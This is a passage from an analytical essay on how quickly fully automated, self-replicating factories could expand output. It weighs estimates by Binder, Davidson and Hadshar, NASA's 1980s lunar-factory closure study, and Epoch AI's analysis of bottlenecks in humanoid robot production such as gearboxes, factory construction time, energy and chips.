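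With a payback time of 0.079 years, or 29 days, machine tools that made only machine tools could double in about 20 days if every other input were supplied. In the actual industry, output per hour takes half a century to double, and American output of machine tools has grown about 1.6% a year since 1900.

Part of the gap may come from the estimate itself. The government publishes capital stocks for only about 70 broad groups of industries, so the model gives a lathe maker the average capital of machinery makers in general. Old sales records allow a rough check. Suppose machine-tool builders bought a tenth of all machine tools made, as Brown & Sharpe's records suggest, each machine lasted twenty years, and the industry grew 5% a year. Each year the builders then had to buy machines equal to 10% of their stock, half for replacement and half for growth. Since those purchases were also a tenth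 of the industry's yearly output, the stock was worth about one year's output, and the payback time was about a year. Running the machines three times as many hours would cut it to four months.

Four months is several times longer than Binder's figure but still very short compared with the industry's history. An industry with a one-year payback that grows 1.6% a year needs only 1.6% of its output to expand its own stock of machines. Builders could have spared far more, so a shortage of machine tools rarely held them back. Growth was usually limited by a lack of customers and workers, and output grew quickly when the Second World War eased both shortages.

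The payback time sets an upper limit on growth, and the machine tool industry grew far more slowly than that for two hundred years. Replacing human workers with robots would remove one of the reasons. Growth would still fall well short of the limit unless people wanted the output and every other industry could expand fast enough to keep up, as the power stations had to in the invented economy.

### Two rougher estimates

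Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note they describe as rough, for the research organisation Forethought. They expect physical output to rise in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, for instance by watching through cameras and giving advice. They think this could raise output about tenfold, with a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. These gains probably overlap, since top firms do well partly because they employ better workers. Output would then stop rising, because people can only work so efficiently.

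In the next stage, robots would replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take.

One way to estimate how fast factories could double is to compare what they produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value went into more capital, factories would produce the equivalent of their existing capital in about 2.1 years, or in about 17 months if each new factory started work at once. Davidson and Hadshar adjust for construction time and labour costs, then for factories that run at night and for AI managers that might make them two to four times as productive. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

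This comparison is flawed because value added includes what the workers produce. Wages take very roughly half, so capital alone earns about $1.3 trillion a year and needs 4.2 years to replace itself. To keep the other half, the owners have to buy robots that can do the workers' jobs. At Binder's prices, $0.15 trillion of robots would do $1.3 trillion of work a year, and the payback time would stay at about 2.1 years. At $300,000 a robot it would be 2.6 years, excluding the cost of computing. So the objection matters a great deal if robots can't do the work, but much less if they are only expensive.

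The estimate also implies a rate of 0.48 a year before accounting for wear, close to Binder's 0.56 for plants running at their current hours. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because Forethought credits Binder with suggesting the approach and both calculations use data from the same government agency.

The other way is to compare the cost of a robot with a worker's wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because robots would also need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. They then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

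The note rightly puts less weight on this method. A wage measures what one more worker adds to an economy that already has the machines for that worker to use. The first million robots could earn roughly that much by filling vacancies and working night shifts, but the hundred-millionth could do so only if people had also built the machines to go with it. The note is also slightly inconsistent. Its main text gives a time on the order of a year for the first doubling, while its appendix gives "on the order of a few years" for early doublings. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, with people building them.

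### Whether the doublings would get shorter

Davidson and Hadshar argue that growth would then accelerate, because robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them. An experience curve describes how a product's unit cost falls each time the total number ever made doubles. If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles, which is the effect of a rising A in σA − δ.

Nobody has good data on the experience curve for robots, so the note uses figures from other industries, where production has to double between one and ten times before the cost halves. The figure is three for the whole economy and 0.2 for computer chips, an extreme case. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five for robots. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

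| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Years until output is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| Cost never falls | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The row for three doublings is close to the accelerating path described at the start, but output on that path took 89 years to grow a thousandfold because the first doubling took 23. Full automation accounts for most of the speedup in this table, since output would grow a thousandfold in ten years even if costs never fell.

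Davidson and Hadshar extend the curves much further, to about 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times the number built so far. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power that many, and that learning over that range would cut the doubling time to days or hours. To check whether doubling in days is possible, they note that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But no one has observed an experience curve over anything like a billionfold increase in production. Animals also eat what other organisms have already made, so their doubling times leave out most of the supply chain.

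It isn't clear that these curves apply even over the first few doublings. Robots are such a small part of the whole system that their experience curve is a poor guide to how fast it would grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making both robots and computing free raises the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85. Larger gains would have to come from cheaper buildings, machinery and power. Forethought concedes that any type of capital with a less favourable curve could hold back the rest.

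A further difficulty is that much of the productivity gain in machine tools may have come from other industries. Output has grown about 1.6% a year, so the total ever made has doubled roughly every 43 years, while output per hour of labour has doubled about every 54. On an experience curve, labour per machine therefore halves with every 1.25 doublings of cumulative production, which is steep by the standards of the note. But during those 54 years, chemists developed carbide and its coatings, and the electronics industry developed the computers that now control the machines. If this outside work caused most of the gain, builders who fitted 1.25 doublings into a single year would get much less of it.

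The wartime expansion came close to testing this, but the figures for hours and output are too rough to settle the question. An experience curve shows that cost fell as production rose. Predicting the course of an industrial explosion would also require knowing how much of that fall was caused by production itself.

### What divides the forecasts

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. It cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 work as an example. Binder's essay mentions a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate, presumably Acemoglu's, that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that the estimate essentially assumes AI will keep only the abilities it had in 2023. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews the arguments on both sides, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a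 year. Every growth rate in Binder's table is higher than that, including the one that assumes part of the output is consumed.

The two groups differ mainly on how much of the work machines will do. Trammell and Korinek analyse an economy in which output depends partly on something nobody can make more of. If the inputs the economy can make earn a share α of income, long-run output grows at a rate of a/(1 − α), where a is the growth rate of technology. This is the self-use formula again, and the table uses a = 1.3%.

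| Share of income earned by inputs the economy can make | Long-run growth a year |
|---|---|
| One third (roughly today) | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 3.3% |
| 0.8 | 6.5% |
| 0.95 | 26% |

An economist who expects machines to take over much more work, but far from all of it, will predict a few extra percentage points of growth. One who expects machines to do everything, so that the only fixed inputs are land and other natural resources, which earn about 5% of income, will predict growth more than ten times faster than today's. Both can use the same formula, which supports Binder's claim that forecasts of slow growth are really forecasts that full automation won't happen, and so are more about technology than economics.

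But some of the disagreement is about economics. The formula assumes that plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the growth explosion is tamed by weak links, which are tasks that other tasks can't easily replace and that hold back output however well machines do the rest. They find that the productivity of American capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general efficiency combined. Machines have improved very quickly for a long time while the economy grew steadily, just as cutting tools did in the machine shop.

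Binder replies that a few tasks left to people would matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had been automated could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At his central rate of 0.79 a year, that would take less than four years. The remaining task would limit how large the economy eventually became, but it would not prevent several years of explosive growth first. The argument requires that a former accountant or driver can learn the remaining task. That may be true of sorting parts or watching a machine, but not of work as skilled as Maudslay's.

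Binder's calculation assumes full automation, so it can't be used to estimate how likely full automation is. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely one is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* warns against high confidence because such forecasts use growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. A workforce that factories can manufacture would be one such untested condition.

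## What would still slow factories that copy themselves

Robotic arms already help to build other robots, but every robot factory depends on its staff and on suppliers of steel, chips, motors and machine tools. Closure is the share of the parts, materials and work it needs that a production system can supply itself. A system with 100% closure could copy itself without outside help, but one with 90% closure can grow only as fast as outsiders provide the other 10%.

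### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara spent ten weeks designing a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. Their report, NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), was one of the first detailed attempts to work out what closure would take. Until then, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), technical publications had mentioned self-replicating robots only fleetingly. *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 memorandum by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro from another NASA centre, also discussed closure.

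The lunar factory in Freitas and Zachary (1981) starts from a "seed" of 100 tons of machinery. Robots level the ground and dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant extracts useful elements, and workshops turn these into parts for other robots to assemble, all under a canopy of solar cells. Freitas and Zachary designed the seed to make 100 tons of its own machinery a year, enough for one copy, but called their figures crude estimates.

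They also divided closure into three kinds. A factory needs the means to make and assemble its parts (matter), to power the work (energy) and to control it (information). If people on Earth steered the lunar robots by radio, the factory could still copy itself physically, but it would lack closure in information.

To estimate closure in materials, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. That amount depends on how many chemical elements the machinery contains.

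| Mix of materials in the machinery | Chemical elements | Soil for 100% closure, kg per kg of product |
|---|---|---|
| The mix that American industry uses | 84 | 2,984 |
| The average mix of materials people use, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil is enough for over 90% closure. The last few per cent require ten to a thousand times more digging, so NASA suggested it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

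Even if each new factory needs only a small share of imported parts, total imports grow as the factories multiply. If each 100-ton copy needs 5 tons of these "vitamins", the tenth doubling, from 512 factories to 1,024, needs 2,560 tons. The factories can keep doubling only if their suppliers' output doubles too. The vitamins are also harder to make than their weight suggests, because they are things like microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

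Parts raise a similar problem, because the tools that make them have parts of their own. *Are self replicating machines feasible* counts a factory as fully closed only if it can make every component and all the tools that make those components. If making each part adds an average of m new parts to the list, and m is less than 1, the full list is 1/(1 − m) times as long as the original, by the same formula as for the self-use share. A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if m is 0.5 and to 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Industry on Earth makes all its own machines, so the list ends somewhere, but Freitas and Zachary noted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

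### What people still do

The world's industry as a whole already copies itself, with people supplying the control and much of the labour. One measure of progress towards closure is how many people a given amount of machining needs. Freitas and Zachary describe a 1970s system at the Ingersoll-Rand Company in which a central computer ran six numerically controlled machine tools. With three operators and a supervisor on each 12-hour shift, it did work that would otherwise have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators. The same number of workers could therefore do about seven times as much machining, but the company would have to hire more people to grow beyond that.

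In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc, a large maker of machine-tool controls and robots, announced a plant where robots would build other robots almost without people. Its targets were $70 million of robots and other equipment in the first year with 100 staff, and $300 million a year with 200 staff within five years. The plan therefore still called for twice as many people to make about four times as much.

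Today, a machining cell can run through the night if people have loaded it with metal and sharp cutters. Before that, someone has to write and test the program and set up the job. Afterwards, people replace worn cutters, clear tangled metal chips, find out why a part is outside its tolerance, repair breakdowns and bring more material. Most of these jobs vary from day to day. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but engineers had to program every motion in advance because the arms could neither see nor think. Newer systems trained on recordings of people operating robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This is real progress on unpredictable work, but it is still a long way from aligning a lathe spindle to within a few micrometres.

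Humanoid robots don't yet replace many factory workers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They think customers bought most of them for research or marketing, because the robots can do little useful work. Agility, an American maker, currently produces about 150 to 500 humanoids a year at its RoboFab plant. It aims to make 10,000 a year there and plans to employ 500 people. That would be 20 robots a year for each employee, not counting the people who make the motors, gearboxes and chips.

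Low closure in today's factories is weak evidence that high closure is impossible. A firm on Earth buys parts and hires people whenever that costs less than automating, so it has little reason to make and automate everything itself. NASA's team made this point in 1982. They expected people to keep working in factories for a long time, partly because some tasks would prove unexpectedly hard to automate, and thought fully automatic factories would have their main advantage in places where workers can't easily go.

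### Waiting for new factories

Even if robots could do all this work, they would still need buildings and equipment, which take time to put in place. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually ten to twelve. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take only six to ten months. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months.

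A short calculation shows how much this waiting matters. Let r be the rate at which an economy could grow if new capital started work immediately, and w the number of years between paying for capital and using it. Capital that starts work today was paid for w years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−g × w), so

g = r × e^(−g × w)

The table solves this for Binder's central rate of 0.79 a year and for an economy whose capital is ten times as productive.

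| Wait before new capital works | Growth rate if r = 0.79 | Growth rate if r = 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 7.9 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.0 |

Making capital ten times more productive would make growth ten times faster if new factories took no time to build, but only about three times faster if they took a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also concludes that at high growth rates, building time largely sets the pace and better capital adds little. For the doubling time to fall to days, as Davidson and Hadshar's experience curves imply, building times would have to fall almost as far as costs.

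Binder thinks waiting slows growth but doesn't prevent it. In his full model, a half-year wait for everything gives a growth rate of 0.58 a year, close to the 0.59 in the table. A two-year wait for buildings and a six-month wait for equipment give 0.46, which means the economy doubles in 18 months. He argues that the average wait is about half the building time, because builders spend the money gradually. He expects robot crews working day and night to build large factories in three to six months, with an average wait of two or three months.

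His shortest times assume that AI eliminates all regulatory delay. That is a large assumption. Factories in China and the West need similar concrete and equipment, so much of the difference in building time presumably comes from permits, contracts and the supply of builders. In any country, concrete and furnace linings would still need time to cure, and a new chip plant would still need time to get most of its chips to work.

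The space and labour needed to make robots at scale would also slow growth. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor (10 square kilometres), roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The floor area estimate assumes that a plant like RoboFab can reach 60% of its stated target. At RoboFab's current output, 10 million robots would need at least twelve times as much space, though RoboFab is probably making so few robots because it has few customers.

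### Gearboxes and the machines that cut them

Most components would not delay robot production for long. Building a million humanoids a year, for example, would use less than 0.1% of the world's camera output. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them.

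Denain and Rivière's design uses six planetary reducers for joints that bear heavy loads and four cycloidal reducers for joints such as elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type limits output to 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times the 2025 figure, or five doublings, which would take two and a half years at the recent pace of one doubling every six months. The true limit is lower, because other customers, such as makers of industrial robots, also need reducers. Robots with dexterous hands could each need three times as many reducers, although simpler grippers may be good enough for warehouse work.

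Doubling the supply of every type of reducer would raise the limit to only a million humanoids. Factories would next run short of torque sensors and of the encoders that measure a joint's angle, since the supply of each is enough for about 1.25 million humanoids. The roller screws that push and pull the legs would run short at 1.5 million. The estimates for these other parts are probably too low, because few manufacturers publish their output. Rosenberg found the same pattern in bicycle factories, where faster shaping of wheel hubs left drilling as the slow step.

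Machine tools are part of this bottleneck. Reducer makers cut gear teeth on specialised machines and often finish them on grinders, to tolerances of a few micrometres. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives delivery times of weeks for standard machinery and over a year for specialised items. A precision gear grinder is a specialised item, so a reducer maker that wants to expand may wait many months for a new one. If many reducer makers order at once, the wait also depends on how fast the grinder builders can expand.

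Reducers are still much easier to make than computer chips, since they don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are about a thousand times coarser. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

### How fast production has surged before

To see how quickly factories respond to sudden demand, Denain and Rivière compared production growth before and after several shocks. A multiplier of 2 in the table means output doubled in a year. The last column converts the multiplier after the shock into a doubling time.

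| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
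| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

They conclude that a shock typically raises the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This range excludes the largest rise, for rubber (4.65), and the smallest, for drones (1.2), so past shocks are a less precise guide than the range suggests. American machine tools, whose output doubled every 12 or 13 months early in the Second World War, would be near the middle of the table.

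The authors imagine that demand for humanoids surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, especially with reducers. If each robot worked around the clock and matched a person hour for hour, 10 million robots could do the work of about 44 million full-time workers. That much output would matter a great deal, but it would come three years after the surge began.

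Wartime surges drew on the rest of the economy, as car factories switched to making military vehicles and workers moved from other jobs. A single industry can grow this way for a few years, but an entire economy can't take over factories from elsewhere. The table is therefore better evidence about the first few million robots than about the stage when robots build most of the new factories. The paper mostly sets that stage aside and assumes that ordinary engineers and workers run everything.

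### Minerals and energy

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer ores and deeper wells, which need more equipment per ton. Binder raised the capital that mining needs in his model and recalculated the growth rate from its starting value of 0.79.

| Capital needed per unit of output, compared with today | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
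| Oil and gas only | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metals would slow growth only slightly. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much mining capital over the first several doublings, and iron about 1.5 times, which together would cut the growth rate by about 0.02. Oil would slow growth much more, because a fourfold expansion of the economy would largely use up the reserves. But even in the worst case in the table, the economy would double about every four years.

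Coal would last far longer than oil, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. For an all-electric economy, Binder calculates a rate of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, using projected 2030 costs. The solar figure is probably too high, because his plants run day and night and four hours of storage doesn't last until morning. They would need more batteries, wind or some other source after dark.

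Electricity supply also delays the start. In Binder's simulation of the change from today's economy, machinery and metals double in months because both industries are small today and receive heavy investment. Electricity takes about four years because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests how much that figure depends on investment and waiting times. With 30% of output invested and a one-year wait before new capital starts work, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand faster. Scrapping unneeded buildings and machines for their materials saves a few months at most.

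The simulation also suggests that a small initial investment would delay growth less than one might expect. In a simpler version, investors put part of today's output into separate, fully automated factories that reinvest everything they make. If they invest 13% of output, about what Americans spend on physical capital now, the economy doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years because most of the later growth comes from the factories reinvesting their own output.

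These results depend on factories being able to buy whatever they need, and Binder's model can't easily show when they can't. It has only 71 industries, so a shortage of gearboxes is hidden in the total for machinery. He also leaves order queues out of his delays, reasoning that a long queue for turbines or transformers reflects how many customers are waiting, not how long each machine takes to build. That makes sense for the long-run growth rate, but in the first few years, waiting in a queue still delays a factory. In late 1942, American machine-tool builders had nine months of unfilled orders even though they had greatly increased their output.

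### One task in twenty

People might also go on doing part of the work. Binder's claim that production could grow 20-fold if one task in 20 stayed manual comes from a simple ratio:

largest possible growth in output = share of workers who can do the task ÷ share of today's work it takes up

If everyone can do the task and it takes up a twentieth of today's work, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. This rests on several assumptions:

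- The task takes up a twentieth of all working hours. A count of job types would not do, since a few kinds of job might occupy half the workforce.
- Doubling output takes twice as much of the task, and people get no faster at it.
- Everyone who loses another job can do this one, is willing to, and lives where the factories need them or can move there.

The assumption about who can do the task matters most, as the table shows.

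| Share of today's work that stays manual | Growth in output if everyone can do it | If a quarter of workers can | If a tenth can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100-fold | 25-fold | 10-fold |
| 1 in 20 | 20-fold | 5-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 in 10 | 10-fold | 2.5-fold | none |

At Binder's central rate, a fivefold expansion would take two years and a doubling less than one. If a task still needed people, then once every capable worker was doing it, output could grow only as fast as workers got better at it or more people learned it. Nineteenth-century machine-tool builders faced a similar limit because they could cut parts quickly but needed skilled fitters to scrape the slides of every lathe.

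Training would probably limit growth before the supply of capable people did. If output doubles every 10 or 11 months, so must the number of people doing the manual task. In the early 1940s, when demand was urgent and many people were looking for work, American machine-tool builders quadrupled their workforce in four years, a doubling every two years. Employers could match the faster pace for a task that people learn in a few weeks, but not for one that takes a four-year apprenticeship.

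Binder also expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks before they become a limit. Jones and Tonetti's history supports part of this. They estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the output from all inputs together) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. Little of the growth came from better machines doing the same tasks. These preliminary numbers suggest that businesses do keep finding new tasks for machines. But doing so for 73 years produced ordinary growth, and Binder's argument requires the remaining tasks to be automated within a few years.

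### The loop through computer chips

Chips form another physical loop, because AI systems run on them and could help design and make more of them. Software forms a faster loop. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare how long each way of improving AI takes to feed back on itself.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Authors' chance that this loop alone would speed up over time |
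|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip design and technology | Many months to update factories and make enough new chips | About 65% |
| Number of chips made | Years to build new chip factories | About 80% |

The chances leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war. The loop with the highest estimated chance of accelerating, 80%, is also the slowest. The reason given for the 80% is that robots would build more robots and chip factories, as in the robot workshop, while their technology also improved. But the 80% doesn't measure how soon the acceleration would start. If a chip factory took four years to build, the average wait would be about two years. With that wait, the growth rate would be only about 1 a year even if capital were ten times better, as the last row of the table of waiting times shows.

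Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to work on the quickest loop first and turn to chip factories last. Chip production is the loop most like the one in machine tools. Both need buildings, precise equipment and people, and a maker that wants to expand must wait for other makers to deliver machines. Better chip designs can avoid some of this wait, because an existing factory can start printing a new design within weeks. Even so, printing as many new chips as already exist would take about a year, judging by the yearly doubling of Nvidia's AI chip sales.

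Chips could also slow robot production directly. Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times as many operations a second as a human brain. One server could then control 30 robots, so 10 million robots would need about 2.7 million chips. Each robot's share of the server and its data centre would cost about $14,000, about half the price of its $30,000 body.

Binder takes his figure for the brain from an estimate whose plausible range covers a factor of ten thousand. At the top of that range, each robot would need about 27 chips and $1.4 million of computing equipment. A robot doing $260,000 of work a year would take more than five years to pay for itself, compared with six weeks for the body alone in his central case. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly, and further falls would shorten the payback time. Until that cost had fallen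 a long way, though, the supply of chips would limit the number of robots more than the supply of gearboxes would.
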